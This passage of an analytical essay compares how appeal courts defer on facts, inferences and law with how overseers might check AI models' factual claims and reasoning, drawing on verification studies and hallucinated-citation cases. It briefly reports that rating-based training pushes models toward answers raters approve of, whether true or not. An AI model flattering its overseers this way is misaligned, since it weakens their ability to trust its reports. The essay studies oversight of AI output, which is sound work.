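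*U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), available on FindLaw, shows how the U.S. Supreme Court distinguishes between facts, inferences and law. Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its parent company, MBP. U.S. Bank rejected Lakeridge's plan to reorganize. To get the plan approved anyway, Lakeridge needed another class of creditors to consent, and consent from an "insider" such as MBP would not count.

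Kathleen Bartlett, who sat on MBP's board, then offered MBP's $2.76 million claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to the plan. Bartlett and Rabkin were dating, and U.S. Bank argued that this made Rabkin an insider too. The bankruptcy judge disagreed, finding that Rabkin had properly looked into the purchase and made it as a speculative investment, and that the couple had separate homes and finances.

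The justices broke the dispute into its parts:

| Question | Kind | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| What legal test decides who is an insider? | Law | Fresh |
| What were Rabkin's relationships and motives? | Fact | Clear error |
| Given those facts, did the sale go ahead as if buyer and seller were strangers? | Mixed | Clear error, because the work is mainly factual |

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, explained that mixed questions "are not all alike". Appeal courts should normally decide a question afresh when it requires judges to work out what the law means, and defer when it takes them deep into the details of one case. So the Court asked whether the work was mainly legal or mainly factual, and which court was better suited to it. The meaning of dealing as strangers was already clear, so a fresh review would have done little to clarify the law for later cases. The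 bankruptcy judge had also heard the witnesses and knew the record best. The Court deferred even though it described this last step as a factual inference from undisputed basic facts.

The standard of review can change with the legal test, because the test determines how much legal work remains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, warned that a different test for insiders might have called for a different standard of review. Justice Anthony Kennedy doubted that the bankruptcy judge had reached the right result, since nobody seemed to have asked whether other buyers would have paid more than $5,000. One appeal judge had thought the finding clearly wrong. But the Court had agreed to decide only the standard of review, so the finding stood.

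### Death threats and persecution

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana came to the United States from El Salvador in 2021 with his wife and child, and they applied for asylum. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers in 2016 and vowed to kill the whole family. They had moved several times within El Salvador, but men kept finding them, demanding money and threatening to leave him like his half-brothers. One of the men assaulted him when he visited his hometown.

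The immigration judge believed all of this and still refused asylum. Under the local federal appeals court's case law, death threats counted as past persecution only if they were menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evidence of that. On the risk of future persecution, the judge noted that moving had often kept the family safe and that the danger returned when Urias-Orellana went back to his hometown or nearby. The immigration appeals board agreed.

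When the case reached the Supreme Court, the only open question was whether the facts met the legal test. Nobody disputed the facts or challenged the test itself. Five federal appeals courts had been deferring to the immigration authorities on that question. Six had said they would defer on the facts and decide the rest afresh, though they had not always done so.

The Court unanimously held that appeal judges must accept the answer unless "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary", a standard even more deferential than clear error. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted that persecution was a mixed question of fact and law, but concluded that Congress wanted courts to defer on all of it. The Court had deferred in this way in *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), and four years later Congress passed a law with very similar wording.

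Jackson added that deference was justified because asylum decisions depend mainly on findings about what happened to the applicant and whether the applicant is telling the truth. That is true of many asylum cases but does little to justify deference in this one. The immigration judge had believed the only witness, so the appeal judges could have accepted all the testimony and still asked whether such threats amounted to persecution.

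Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access to Judicial Review*, objects to the Court's use of the 1992 case. A guerrilla group in Guatemala had tried to recruit Elias-Zacarias, and the dispute was whether he faced persecution because of his political opinions. Valdez argues that the persecutor's motive is a fact, while deciding whether harm is bad enough to count as persecution means applying a legal definition. This is a strong criticism of the Court's reading of its precedent, but Valdez goes too far in saying that the justices found the question strictly factual, because they wrote that it "turns on more than just the facts".

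Other critics worry about consistency. Sarah Paoletti, in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted*, cites scholars who call the asylum system "refugee roulette" and who told the Court that judicial review had kept decisions somewhat consistent. The ruling leaves one remedy open. The government agreed that appeal courts still decide the legal standard for persecution afresh, so a court could rule that credible death threats alone meet it. But if two immigration judges apply the same standard to nearly identical threats and disagree, an appeal court may now have to uphold both decisions.

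Paoletti also points out that the immigration appeals board does not defer to its own judges in this way. Two months after the ruling, it overturned an immigration judge's decision to protect a transgender woman from Jamaica. It reviewed the judge's predictions about her mistreatment for clear error, but decided afresh whether that mistreatment would be torture. The same sort of step, from agreed facts to a legal category, therefore received fresh review from the board and deference from the courts. This was not a legal contradiction, because they work under different rules.

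### Facts that decide constitutional rights

American appeal judges sometimes look harder at something that is plainly a fact. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that individual instruments seemed to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found that the statement was false, because the sound had only moved along the wall between the two speakers, and that the engineer behind the review had known it was false. Bose needed the second finding because the Constitution, to protect free speech, allowed it to win only if the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

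What the engineer knew, like what the Bessemer City hiring committee was thinking, is a fact about state of mind. Yet in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), less than a year before *Anderson*, the Supreme Court held that appeal judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proved such knowledge clearly enough. The majority accepted that the engineer had been an unconvincing witness, but reasoned that a poor explanation at trial did not prove the engineer had noticed the mistake when writing the review. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that state of mind is an ordinary question of fact and that the trial judge was better placed to decide it.

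Rehnquist was probably right about what kind of question it was, but the majority worried that a wrong finding could punish lawful speech and make other publishers more cautious. The Court acknowledged this exception in *Lakeridge*, noting that when constitutional rights are at stake, it has often favored fresh review even of questions that require judges to examine the factual record closely. If *Anderson* had concerned constitutional protection of speech rather than a job, the appeals court might have been free to disagree with the trial judge about the evidence.

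### Facts about the world

In 1942 the American scholar Kenneth Culp Davis called the facts of a particular dispute "adjudicative" and the general facts that judges use in shaping the law "legislative". For example, whether one town's speed cameras reduced its crashes is an adjudicative fact that matters mainly to that town, while the legislative question of whether speed cameras generally reduce crashes could come up in lawsuits all over the country.

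Deference is harder to defend for general facts. Two trial judges could read the same studies and reach opposite conclusions about whether cameras work, and an appeal court that deferred to both would be accepting contradictory findings. The evidence is also often published research, which an appeal judge can read as easily as a trial judge.

American courts have not settled how to review findings about general facts. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court considered studies of whether juries convict more readily when the trial court excludes people who firmly oppose the death penalty. It doubted that the clear-error standard applied to such facts. But in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), it used that standard to review a finding about whether a sedative would keep prisoners from feeling pain during an execution, even though a drug's effect on the human body is also a very general fact.

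In *Canada v. Bedford* (2013), a challenge to the country's prostitution laws, Canada's Supreme Court held that appeal courts should defer to a trial judge's findings about society at large. Ontario's Court of Appeal had held that it owed such findings no deference. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because appeal judges would otherwise have to repeat the trial judge's work on a record of more than 25,000 pages. It also noted that experts often give evidence about such facts, and that trial judges have to assess those experts. These are legitimate concerns, but a mistaken finding about the effects of a national law can do far more damage than a mistake about one road accident.

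### Checking the reasons and leaving the facts alone

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Court of Cassation, comes closest to an overseer who accepts the facts and checks the reasoning. Jurtas traces it to the French Revolution. The revolutionaries distrusted the old high courts, the *parlements*, because their judges had wielded political power, but they also wanted judges everywhere to interpret the law the same way. So they created a court that could strike down a judgment for misapplying the law but could not decide the case itself.

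The modern Court of Cassation still leaves the facts to lower courts. Before a case reaches it, an ordinary appeal court has usually reconsidered both the facts and the law. If the Court of Cassation finds a legal error, it normally sends the case to another court for a new decision.

The Court of Cassation also examines the reasons in the judgment. It can set a judgment aside because the judges gave no reasons, contradicted themselves, misread a document whose meaning was clear, or did not find enough facts to support the legal result. For example, if an appeal court held a builder liable for negligence without identifying anything the builder had done wrong, the Court of Cassation could set the judgment aside without examining how the builder had behaved.

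This catches gaps and contradictions, but not every bad inference. French law largely leaves lower judges to decide what the evidence makes probable. Suppose they found that crashes fell from 48 to 36 after the cameras went up, and concluded that the cameras caused the drop. The Court of Cassation would not normally strike down that conclusion merely because regression to the mean was a more likely explanation. The reasoning would be statistically weak, but it would be consistent and include every finding the law required.

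### Whether law and fact differ in kind

In "The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction" (2003), the American law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that there is no deep difference between law and fact, because what a law requires is itself a fact. Lawyers infer it from evidence, including the words the legislature passed and how earlier judges read them. According to Allen and Pardo, courts call a question one of law or of fact for practical reasons, such as who ought to decide it and whether the answer matters beyond the case.

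The English judge Sir John Vaughan had said something similar more than three centuries earlier. In 1670 a jury acquitted the Quaker William Penn against the trial judge's instructions, and the jurors went to prison for it. One of them, Bushell, challenged the imprisonment and won. In his judgment, which Morissette (2017) quotes in *Appellate Standards of Review Then and Now*, Vaughan wrote that a juror inferring a fact from testimony "differs nothing in the reason" from a judge inferring the law from earlier cases.

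Morissette, a judge on Quebec's Court of Appeal, also shows how much ideas about correcting mistakes have changed. For centuries in England, jurors could lose their property and freedom if a later jury of twenty-four decided their verdict was false. By the nineteenth century, many lawyers believed that every legal dispute had a single right answer. Morissette argues that, given this belief, virtually any disagreement with a lower court, on law or fact, was a reason to reverse it.

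Jurtas likewise sees the scope of appeals as a choice about institutional design, and concludes that almost any standard of review can reasonably be defended. In Jurtas's own household, neither parent ever overturns the other's decisions about the children. This rule is simple and saves energy, but each parent occasionally has to uphold an aberrant decision, and the two daughters seem to have learned which parent to ask first.

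One reply to Allen and Pardo is that people can choose where to draw a line and still be following a real difference. Jurtas reports wide agreement about the extremes: appeal courts owe trial judges no deference on pure questions of law, and should defer where the trial judge had an advantage in seeing the evidence. That agreement would be surprising if the categories were arbitrary. A statute means the same for everyone it covers, while the position of a van on a road matters to a few people and may depend on testimony that only the trial judge heard.

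Allen and Pardo can accept all of this, because how many people a ruling affects and who has the better evidence are the kind of practical considerations they say courts use. The two considerations usually support the same level of review when the question is what a statute means or where a van was. They often conflict for inferences, because an appeal judge may be as able as the trial judge to draw the conclusion, but reopening it is expensive and benefits only the two parties. This conflict helps explain how English judges could reconsider an inference afresh in 1955 and defer to the same kind of inference in 2014.

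## Separating factual claims from inferences in a model's answer

The Canadian majority in *Housen* doubted that an appeal court could examine an inference apart from the evidence behind it. Separating the two may be easier in an AI model's answer, because models often write out their reasoning sentence by sentence, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Several research groups have divided such answers into factual claims and inferences and checked each kind differently.

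### Sorting an answer step by step

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset for testing verifiers, which are models or programs that judge whether an answer or a step in it is correct. Its main part contains 1,002 answers by three language models to 704 questions. Some questions were about sports or required the model to combine two facts, and others asked for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. The answers averaged 3.4 sentences, and each sentence counted as a step.

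Human checkers went through each answer with up to four questions per step:

1. Is the step relevant to the question? An irrelevant step does not count against the answer.
2. Is the step a factual claim, an inference, or both?
3. If it introduces a fact, does a source support it? The checkers read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and chose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. Researchers call this attribution.
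4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the earlier steps?

An answer passed only if every factual step had full support and every inference followed. Just 200 of the 1,002 passed.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is whether California or Texas has more people. The first step of the answer is that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million. The second step is the inference that Texas has more, and the final answer is "Texas". Texas actually has around 30 million people, so the first step and the final answer are false. The inference is still correct, because 39.53 is more than 39.24. Whoever checks the inference has to assume that the two figures are right.

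*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to medical answers, under which a valid inference from a false premise is not an error unless the step itself asserts something false. This rule helps developers find where an answer first went wrong and avoids counting one mistake several times. It can mislead a user who only wants to know which state has more people. That user could skip the reasoning and check the conclusion, "Texas has more people than California," against a census.

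### Why the two checks were separate tasks

Jacovi and colleagues split the work into two tasks so that different people could do them. To check a fact, someone reads a paragraph closely and compares it with one sentence, ignoring the rest of the answer. Checking an inference requires following the whole answer, using background knowledge and noticing what is missing. The researchers believed these two ways of thinking could interfere with each other, and that people would find it easier to do one at a time. Five people did each task for each answer, and after the pilot rounds some people did only one of the tasks.

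The researchers did not test this by having other people do both checks at once, but they ran a related comparison on four language models. Each model judged whether whole answers were correct, first in a single decision and then by combining separate decisions about each step. Separate decisions worked better for all four. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score for Google's PaLM 2 rose from 62 to 76 and the score for OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 36 to 72. But this procedure separated the steps from one another as well as facts from inferences, so the gain may have come from either change.

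Even with separate tasks, the checkers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on inferences. In 18% of answers, at least one step had no label that at least three of the five checkers chose. The researchers moved those answers into a separate set, so REVEAL's main results leave out many of the hardest cases.

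Models had trouble sorting the steps. When four models labeled steps as factual, inferential or both, the best scored 64 out of 100 and the others between 27 and 52. The best score is less bad than it looks, because the three types count equally in the score and only 1% of steps were both. A model that never recognized those steps but labeled all the others perfectly would score about 66.

Newer models seem better at separating factual claims from inferences. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had people label 580 sentences from answers about videos by whether each described something a viewer could see or hear. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched those labels 84% of the time, averaged over the two groups. An automatic system with that accuracy would still send roughly one sentence in six to the wrong check, and nobody would compare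 a factual claim with a source if the system mistook it for an inference.

### Which kind of step fails more often

In REVEAL, 77.3% of answers contained a step that a source did not fully support, and 18.5% contained an illogical step. Jacovi and colleagues concluded that the models writing the answers had more trouble with facts, while the models checking those answers had more trouble with logic and tended to label inferences correct. The answers came from GPT-3 and two Google models of the same era, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

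These figures also overstate how often the models got facts wrong. When the researchers checked 40 of the unsupported steps, 21 were true. For 13 of those, the Wikipedia paragraph was relevant but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which soccer teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search had fetched the wrong text.

About 39% of factual steps had no support, so if the sample of 40 is typical, around 18% of factual steps were both unsupported and false. Wikipedia contradicted or only partly supported another 18%, and some of those were false too. Of the inferences, 12.5% were wrong. Factual steps were therefore still wrong more often than inferences, but the gap was much smaller than 77 to 18. Many of the inferences were also very easy. In the Texas answer, for example, the second of the two inferences only repeats the first.

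More recent work suggests that the balance depends mostly on the task. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected ten models' answers to questions that came with all the necessary text. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, at least 97% of the errors involved mishandling the evidence, for example by attaching a fact to the wrong person. On questions from logical reasoning exams, including the American law school admission test, at least 98% of the errors were failures of reasoning.

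In their test set, 44–49% of steps were faulty on the Wikipedia questions and 29–31% on the exams. The researchers deliberately picked answers on which AI judges had disagreed, so these are not normal error rates. About half of the answers with a faulty step still reached the right conclusion, so an overseer who checks only final answers would miss many faults of both kinds.

When AI agents do research on the web, some rarer errors do more harm than the most common ones. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gaps in the evidence were the most frequent error, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as skipping a check or settling too early on one candidate answer. Agents also made far more errors per step when they made decisions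 or wrote the final answer than when they searched.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) similarly found that when agents tried to rediscover published scientific findings, most of their errors arose in planning the research or drawing conclusions, including conclusions that were unsupported or too general. So REVEAL's finding that facts are the main weakness does not hold for every current system. An overseer who relied on it might put too little effort into checking a research agent's conclusions.

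Many errors in a model's reasoning do not harm its answer. REVEAL treats a chain of reasoning as no stronger than its weakest step, which makes sense when an answer has three or four sentences. Newer reasoning models write much longer chains, in which they try an approach, abandon it and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the mistaken steps in these chains were not used to derive the final answer. An overseer who gave every step equal attention would waste much of it on abandoned work.

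Wang and colleagues built a checking system that avoids some of this waste. It lists the claims an agent makes, looks for evidence for each one, and traces which later steps rely on the claim. An unsupported guess matters only if the agent later treats it as settled. The system located errors up to 30 percentage points more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

### Systems that check the two kinds differently

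In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) present a system for questions that draw on several passages, which checks each step before the model writes the next one. Every step has to state a single relation between two things, such as that Steven Spielberg directed a certain film. A separate verifier model first checks whether the step moves the answer forward, rather than repeating or wandering. It then checks whether the passages support the step, whether any inference in it holds and, at the end, whether the final answer follows from the steps. If a step fails, the verifier explains why and suggests a correction, and the model tries again.

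SAFE raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6% across five models and three sets of questions. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell slightly, to 75.2%. On a smaller test of 300 questions, SAFE raised the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 86.7% to 90.0%.

The researchers then retrained the verifier with one kind of error left out at a time. Leaving out errors of attribution lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and leaving out errors of logic lowered it by 0.7 to 1.3. This result fits the pattern in GRACE, where questions of this type mostly produced errors with evidence. It doesn't show that factual checks are more useful in general, because all of SAFE's questions could be answered by linking facts in the supplied passages.

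SAFE's categories also show how hard it is to separate factual claims from inferences. If a step connects a film to a director's date of death without first establishing who directed the film, SAFE classifies the mistake as an attribution error, though it could equally count as a gap in the reasoning.

Wan and colleagues' test, MURGAT, scores a model's factual claims but not its inferences. The model answers questions about a video and cites the moments that support each claim. The scoring system discards sentences of reasoning, splits the rest into single facts, and checks whether the cited moments show them. This avoids penalizing a model for not citing video for reasoning that no clip could show. When the researchers had models add citations after writing their answers, some models cited arbitrary moments in the video to support abstract reasoning.

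The MURGAT score therefore doesn't measure whether the conclusion follows, and readers can infer little about the citations from a correct conclusion. On one set of questions that needed a lot of reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86% correctly, but Pro scored 42 out of 100 for its citations and Flash scored 57.

A third system, in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), picks out the checkable steps in a chain of thought and searches the web for evidence on them. It flags a step as a factual error if the sources conflict or if it finds none. REVEAL's sample suggests that many such flags will be false alarms, though a web search should provide support more often than three Wikipedia paragraphs do. The designers accepted false alarms so that the system would miss fewer errors, and left the user to judge each flag.

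Two categories, factual claims and inferences, may be too few. *LSR-Ben* (2026) separates using false outside knowledge, contradicting facts given in the question, miscalculating, and drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. Overseers can catch these errors with, respectively, a search, a second look at the question, a calculator, and careful thought. In the speed-camera memo, a calculator is enough to check the 25% figure, but checking the causal claim takes thought.

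### Summaries that widen a study

A clinical trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 model summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary contains a factual claim that an overseer could compare with the paper, where the drug, the patients and the benefit all appear. The model also inferred a general conclusion about the drug from results for two particular doses over 26 weeks.

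In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of widening a result: applying it to a whole category of people or things, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 widened results in 26–73% of cases, while summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The odds of a widened conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in medical experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made the problem worse.

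Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified the wider claim. Their method counts a change from "coffee did not cause" extra heartbeats to "coffee does not cause" them as widening, though many readers would find that change harmless. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying, because a doctor might act on it without knowing the limits it left out.

Current models still overstate their sources in at least one setting. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, so they had been open until then. In 43 cases a model claimed that an earlier paper answered the question or came close, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the same papers in a separate task, they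 rejected 31 of the 34, so they could make the comparison, but their ordinary answers didn't reflect it. This partly supports REVEAL's decision to make checking a source a separate task.

If a model has read only a paper's abstract, its summary may pass a check against that abstract and still claim more than the full paper warrants. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different places. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion.

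It is safest for overseers to treat a summary of a study as a factual claim only as far as it keeps to the participants, treatment and duration the study covered. Any broader claim is an inference and needs a reason to support it.

### Invented precedents

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case decided in 2023, a lawyer relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. An invented decision is a false factual claim, but the legal reasoning built on it may still be valid, like the inference about Texas.

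The courts' categories are a poor guide here. Precedents are part of the law, but an overseer can check in a minute, without legal judgment, whether a particular decision exists. An overseer who scrutinized the legal reasoning and trusted the citations would have missed the problem in *Mata*.

Other bad citations take more work to detect. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains that it distinguishes invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented real cases, and outdated cases. An overseer can usually check whether a case or quotation is real by finding the text. To decide whether a lawyer has misrepresented a real case, someone has to read the decision and infer what it stands for. Whether the decision covers the client's situation is a mixed question of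 the kind that divides appeal courts.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". These are separate checks, since a lawyer who confirms only that an authority exists can still mislead the court by citing it inaccurately.

Lawyers often skip even the easy check of whether a cited case exists. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of decisions in Charlotin's database at about 712 in late December 2025. By October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal software. Any proposal to scrutinize factual claims lightly has to account for these cases, in which claims that were simple to check still reached a judge unchecked. The database can't be used to estimate how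 often AI tools invent precedents, because it includes only cases that courts noticed. Invented precedents may also be overrepresented in it because they are so easy to prove.

### Estimates

Suppose a model estimates how much water a school uses in a week. It assumes 500 pupils who each use 20 liters a day, multiplies by five days and gets 50,000 liters. No source can confirm that "the school has 500 pupils", even though it looks like a factual claim, because the question isn't about a particular school. If the school had half as many pupils and each used half as much water, the true figure would be a quarter of the estimate, even though the multiplication is correct.

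The checkers in REVEAL had trouble with numbers like these. Jacovi and colleagues found that 10% of the factual steps the checkers disagreed on involved averages or ranges, and 13% involved missing hedges. If a source gives a range and the model picks a number inside it, one checker may think the source supports that number and another may not. Among disputed inferences, 42% involved a calculation or a unit of measurement.

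An overseer can check an estimate by separating the inputs that have sources, such as a published figure for average water use per pupil, from those that are assumptions. For each assumption, the overseer has to ask how far off it could be and how much that would change the result. Checking the arithmetic is easier than checking the inputs and often matters less.

### Inferences that look like facts

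The hardest sentences to sort are those that present several steps as one fact. If the camera memo had said only, "The cameras cut crashes by 25%," an overseer could confirm the percentage from the police records and move on without noticing the causal claim in the word "cut."

*DeepFact* (2026) gives an example from an AI-written research report. One sentence listed Natural Questions among the "multi-hop" question sets (those whose questions require several facts) used to test a system. An AI verifier found the named question sets in the cited paper and marked the sentence as supported. A human checker marked it wrong because researchers generally class Natural Questions as needing only one fact. The model had added a classification to what looked like a plain report of the source.

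Splitting sentences into single claims, as MURGAT does, lets overseers check "crashes fell by 25%" and "the cameras caused the fall" in different ways. Splitting works less well when the source itself contains the inference. If a council press release announced that the cameras cut crashes by 25%, the memo would match its source exactly, but the overseer would still have to ask how the council knew.

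Repetition makes these claims harder to spot. Wang and colleagues observed that research agents often reuse an earlier claim as though it were established, so the harmful step comes well before the visible mistake. A longer memo might continue, "Since the cameras cut crashes by 25%, ten more sites would prevent dozens of crashes a year." Someone checking that inference using REVEAL's method would take the 25% effect as given. To find the weak point, the overseer has to go back to the sentence where the claim first appeared and check what evidence the model had when it wrote it.

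## Whether the courts' reasons for deference apply to AI

Suppose an overseer can sort a model's answer well enough to treat factual claims and inferences differently. The practice of appeal courts would then be a useful guide only if their reasons for deferring to trial judges also hold for AI models. Written out as premises, the argument from law to AI looks like this:

1. Access: whoever found the facts had evidence that the reviewer lacks.
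2. Skill: whoever found the facts is good at finding them.
3. Cost: finding the facts again would take a lot of work and correct few mistakes.
4. Finality: reopening the facts would hurt people who need the matter settled.
5. Uniformity: a mistake about the facts affects one case, while a mistake about the law affects many.
6. Neutrality: whoever found the facts has no stake in the answer.
7. A model's factual claims resemble a trial judge's findings in all these ways, and its inferences resemble rulings on the law.
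8. So overseers should review a model's factual claims deferentially and its inferences afresh.

Courts rarely mention neutrality as a reason for deference, because they expect a judge with a stake in a case to step aside. Half of premise 7 is already doubtful, since courts treat most inferences from evidence as findings of fact. But the argument could still hold without one or two of its premises. For example, American courts defer to trial judges' findings based on documents, even though appeal judges can read the same pages.

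### Access: what the model has seen

A trial judge has watched the witnesses, but a model that answers from memory can't show a comparable advantage. If it writes, without opening a file, that the town had 48 crashes, the number could come from a police report in its training data, from a report about another town, or from no particular source. An overseer with the police records is better placed than the model to determine the number.

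But models increasingly work from evidence, and the case for deference then looks stronger. Suppose a model reads 10,000 documents about a building project. At two minutes each, a person would need more than 330 hours to read them. Like the trial judge in *Fage*, the model has gone through the whole record, while the overseer can read only a sample of it.

But an overseer can open the same files the model opened, if the software logged them, whereas a witness's tone of voice is gone once the trial is over. When the model writes that the steel beams arrived on May 12 and cites the delivery note, checking takes a minute. A claim that none of the documents mentions a crack is much harder to check, because it depends on all 10,000. If 100 of them did mention a crack, an overseer who read 300 at random would miss every one about one time in twenty. If only one did, the overseer would miss it 97%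 of the time. A word search, or a second model that reads everything, would do better.

Running an experiment can put a model in a position closer to the trial judge's. If a chemical test uses up the sample, nobody can repeat it on the same material, and the overseer has to rely on the log. Readings that an instrument saved automatically are evidence, but the model's own account of the test is one more factual claim. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) tells American judges to ask whether an AI-assisted decision is documented openly enough for another court to review it.

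### Skill: how often the model is right

The U.S. Supreme Court offered no evidence that trial judges are good at finding facts. A developer can measure a model's accuracy by giving it thousands of questions with known answers. The results would be a better basis for deference than the courts have.

*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) starts with baseball's "robot umpires", which track the ball by radar. Human umpires get about 8% of their ball and strike calls wrong, and even critics of robot umpires concede that the machines are more accurate. In one arrangement that Major League Baseball tried in the minor leagues, a human umpire calls the pitches and teams can challenge a limited number of calls, which the machine then decides. The umpire's call gets no deference on review, even though where the ball went is a plain question of fact, because the machine has better measurements.

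Legal decisions are harder to score than most factual claims, which a tester can compare with a source. Hasday suggests testing an AI judge by how well its decisions match those of human judges on appeal. A high score would show that the AI resembles appeal judges, but that is only partly reassuring, because appeal judges upheld the convictions of many innocent prisoners in Garrett's study.

A model's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In *GRACE*, nearly all of the models' errors on one kind of question were about evidence, while nearly all of their errors on another were about reasoning. A model that copies numbers from police records almost perfectly may be much worse at recalling such numbers from memory. Even if a model gets 99% of its factual claims right, a report with 200 such claims has an 87% chance of containing at least one false one, assuming the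 errors are unrelated.

A defender of deference could answer that overseers should defer on tasks where the model has a good record. That seems sensible, but it abandons the distinction between facts and inferences. Arithmetic is inference, and a model that uses a calculator is extremely reliable at it. The model's record would justify lightly checking the 25% figure in the camera memo and closely checking any crash count it recalled from memory.

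### Cost: what a second look takes

In court, facts are hard to establish a second time because someone would have to call the witnesses back. Law is easier to recheck because the statutes and earlier decisions are in the library. With AI output, the facts are often easier to check than the inferences. Checking the crash counts against police records takes minutes, while finding out whether the cameras caused the fall in crashes could take a study of other towns. An overseer who followed the courts' reasoning about effort, rather than their rule, would start by rechecking the counts.

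The courts also argued that a second look corrects few mistakes for the effort it takes. This is plausible when two judges read the same ambiguous testimony, but much less so when an overseer can check a number the model recalled against the record.

Some facts are still hard to check. Police records list only the crashes that the police know about, so an overseer who wanted the true total might need hospital data as well. An overseer may have to break open a wall to find out how much steel a builder put in it. Even quick checks add up when a report has hundreds of sentences. An overseer may therefore have to choose which facts to recheck and take some of the hard ones on trust. That is a reason to sort facts by how hard they are to check, but it doesn't justify deferring on all of them.

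### Finality: what reopening disturbs

An appeal court defers after both sides have had a trial, but a model's draft has usually not been through any similar test. If the official finds a wrong crash count before the council meets, correcting it takes a few minutes, and nobody has yet relied on the memo. Once the town has bought the cameras, correcting the count may mean canceling a contract.

Admittedly, an AI's draft can become hard to revise. A research agent may build fifty steps on an early claim, and anyone who reopens that claim has to redo those steps. But this is a reason to check the claim before the agent builds on it. Similarly, if a model is about to send a payment that nobody can recover, checking beforehand is more valuable because the payment is final. Courts use finality to limit review of cases that have already had a full hearing, so their reasoning doesn't justify skipping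 the only check that an AI's claim will get.

### Uniformity: how far a mistake spreads

Appeal courts decide law afresh partly because one ruling governs many later cases, and a model's habits of reasoning can similarly affect many answers. If a popular model tends to assume that traffic cameras caused any fall in crashes that followed their installation, it will give the same bad advice to many towns. This is a reason to scrutinize inferences.

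The reach of a mistake is just as good a reason to scrutinize some factual claims. If a model has learned that the minimum speeding fine in Britain is £60 instead of £100, it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, whereas misreading one town's police report affects only one memo. A mistake's reach depends mostly on whether it concerns the world in general or a single case, and both factual claims and inferences can be of either kind.

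Appeal courts can also make corrections that trial courts must follow, a power most overseers lack. When an official corrects the camera memo, the model will make the same mistake for the next town unless its developer learns of the error and changes the model. Developers do collect such corrections, and for them uniformity is a strong argument, since one fix can improve millions of answers. But a developer looking for a recurring error would do better to study many answers together than to decide each one afresh.

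### Neutrality: whether the model has a stake

Judges earn the same salary whoever wins, and AI models earn nothing. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025), one attraction of AI systems is that they work without the social and economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest.

Training creates a different pressure, because companies train models partly on people's ratings, which favors answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are true. The closer legal comparison may be with Phyllis Anderson's lawyer, who drafted findings for the judge to sign. But that judge had already settled the essentials, and the other side could object to the draft. Most AI answers reach the user without either safeguard.

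Approval does coincide with truth when raters check well, and a statement that someone can look up is usually easier to check than a chain of reasoning. So training may make a model's checkable factual claims more trustworthy than its inferences. This is probably the best support for the argument from law that comes from how developers build models. But it depends on raters continuing to check the facts, and the argument implies that they should check them less.

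### Fresh review of everything AI touches

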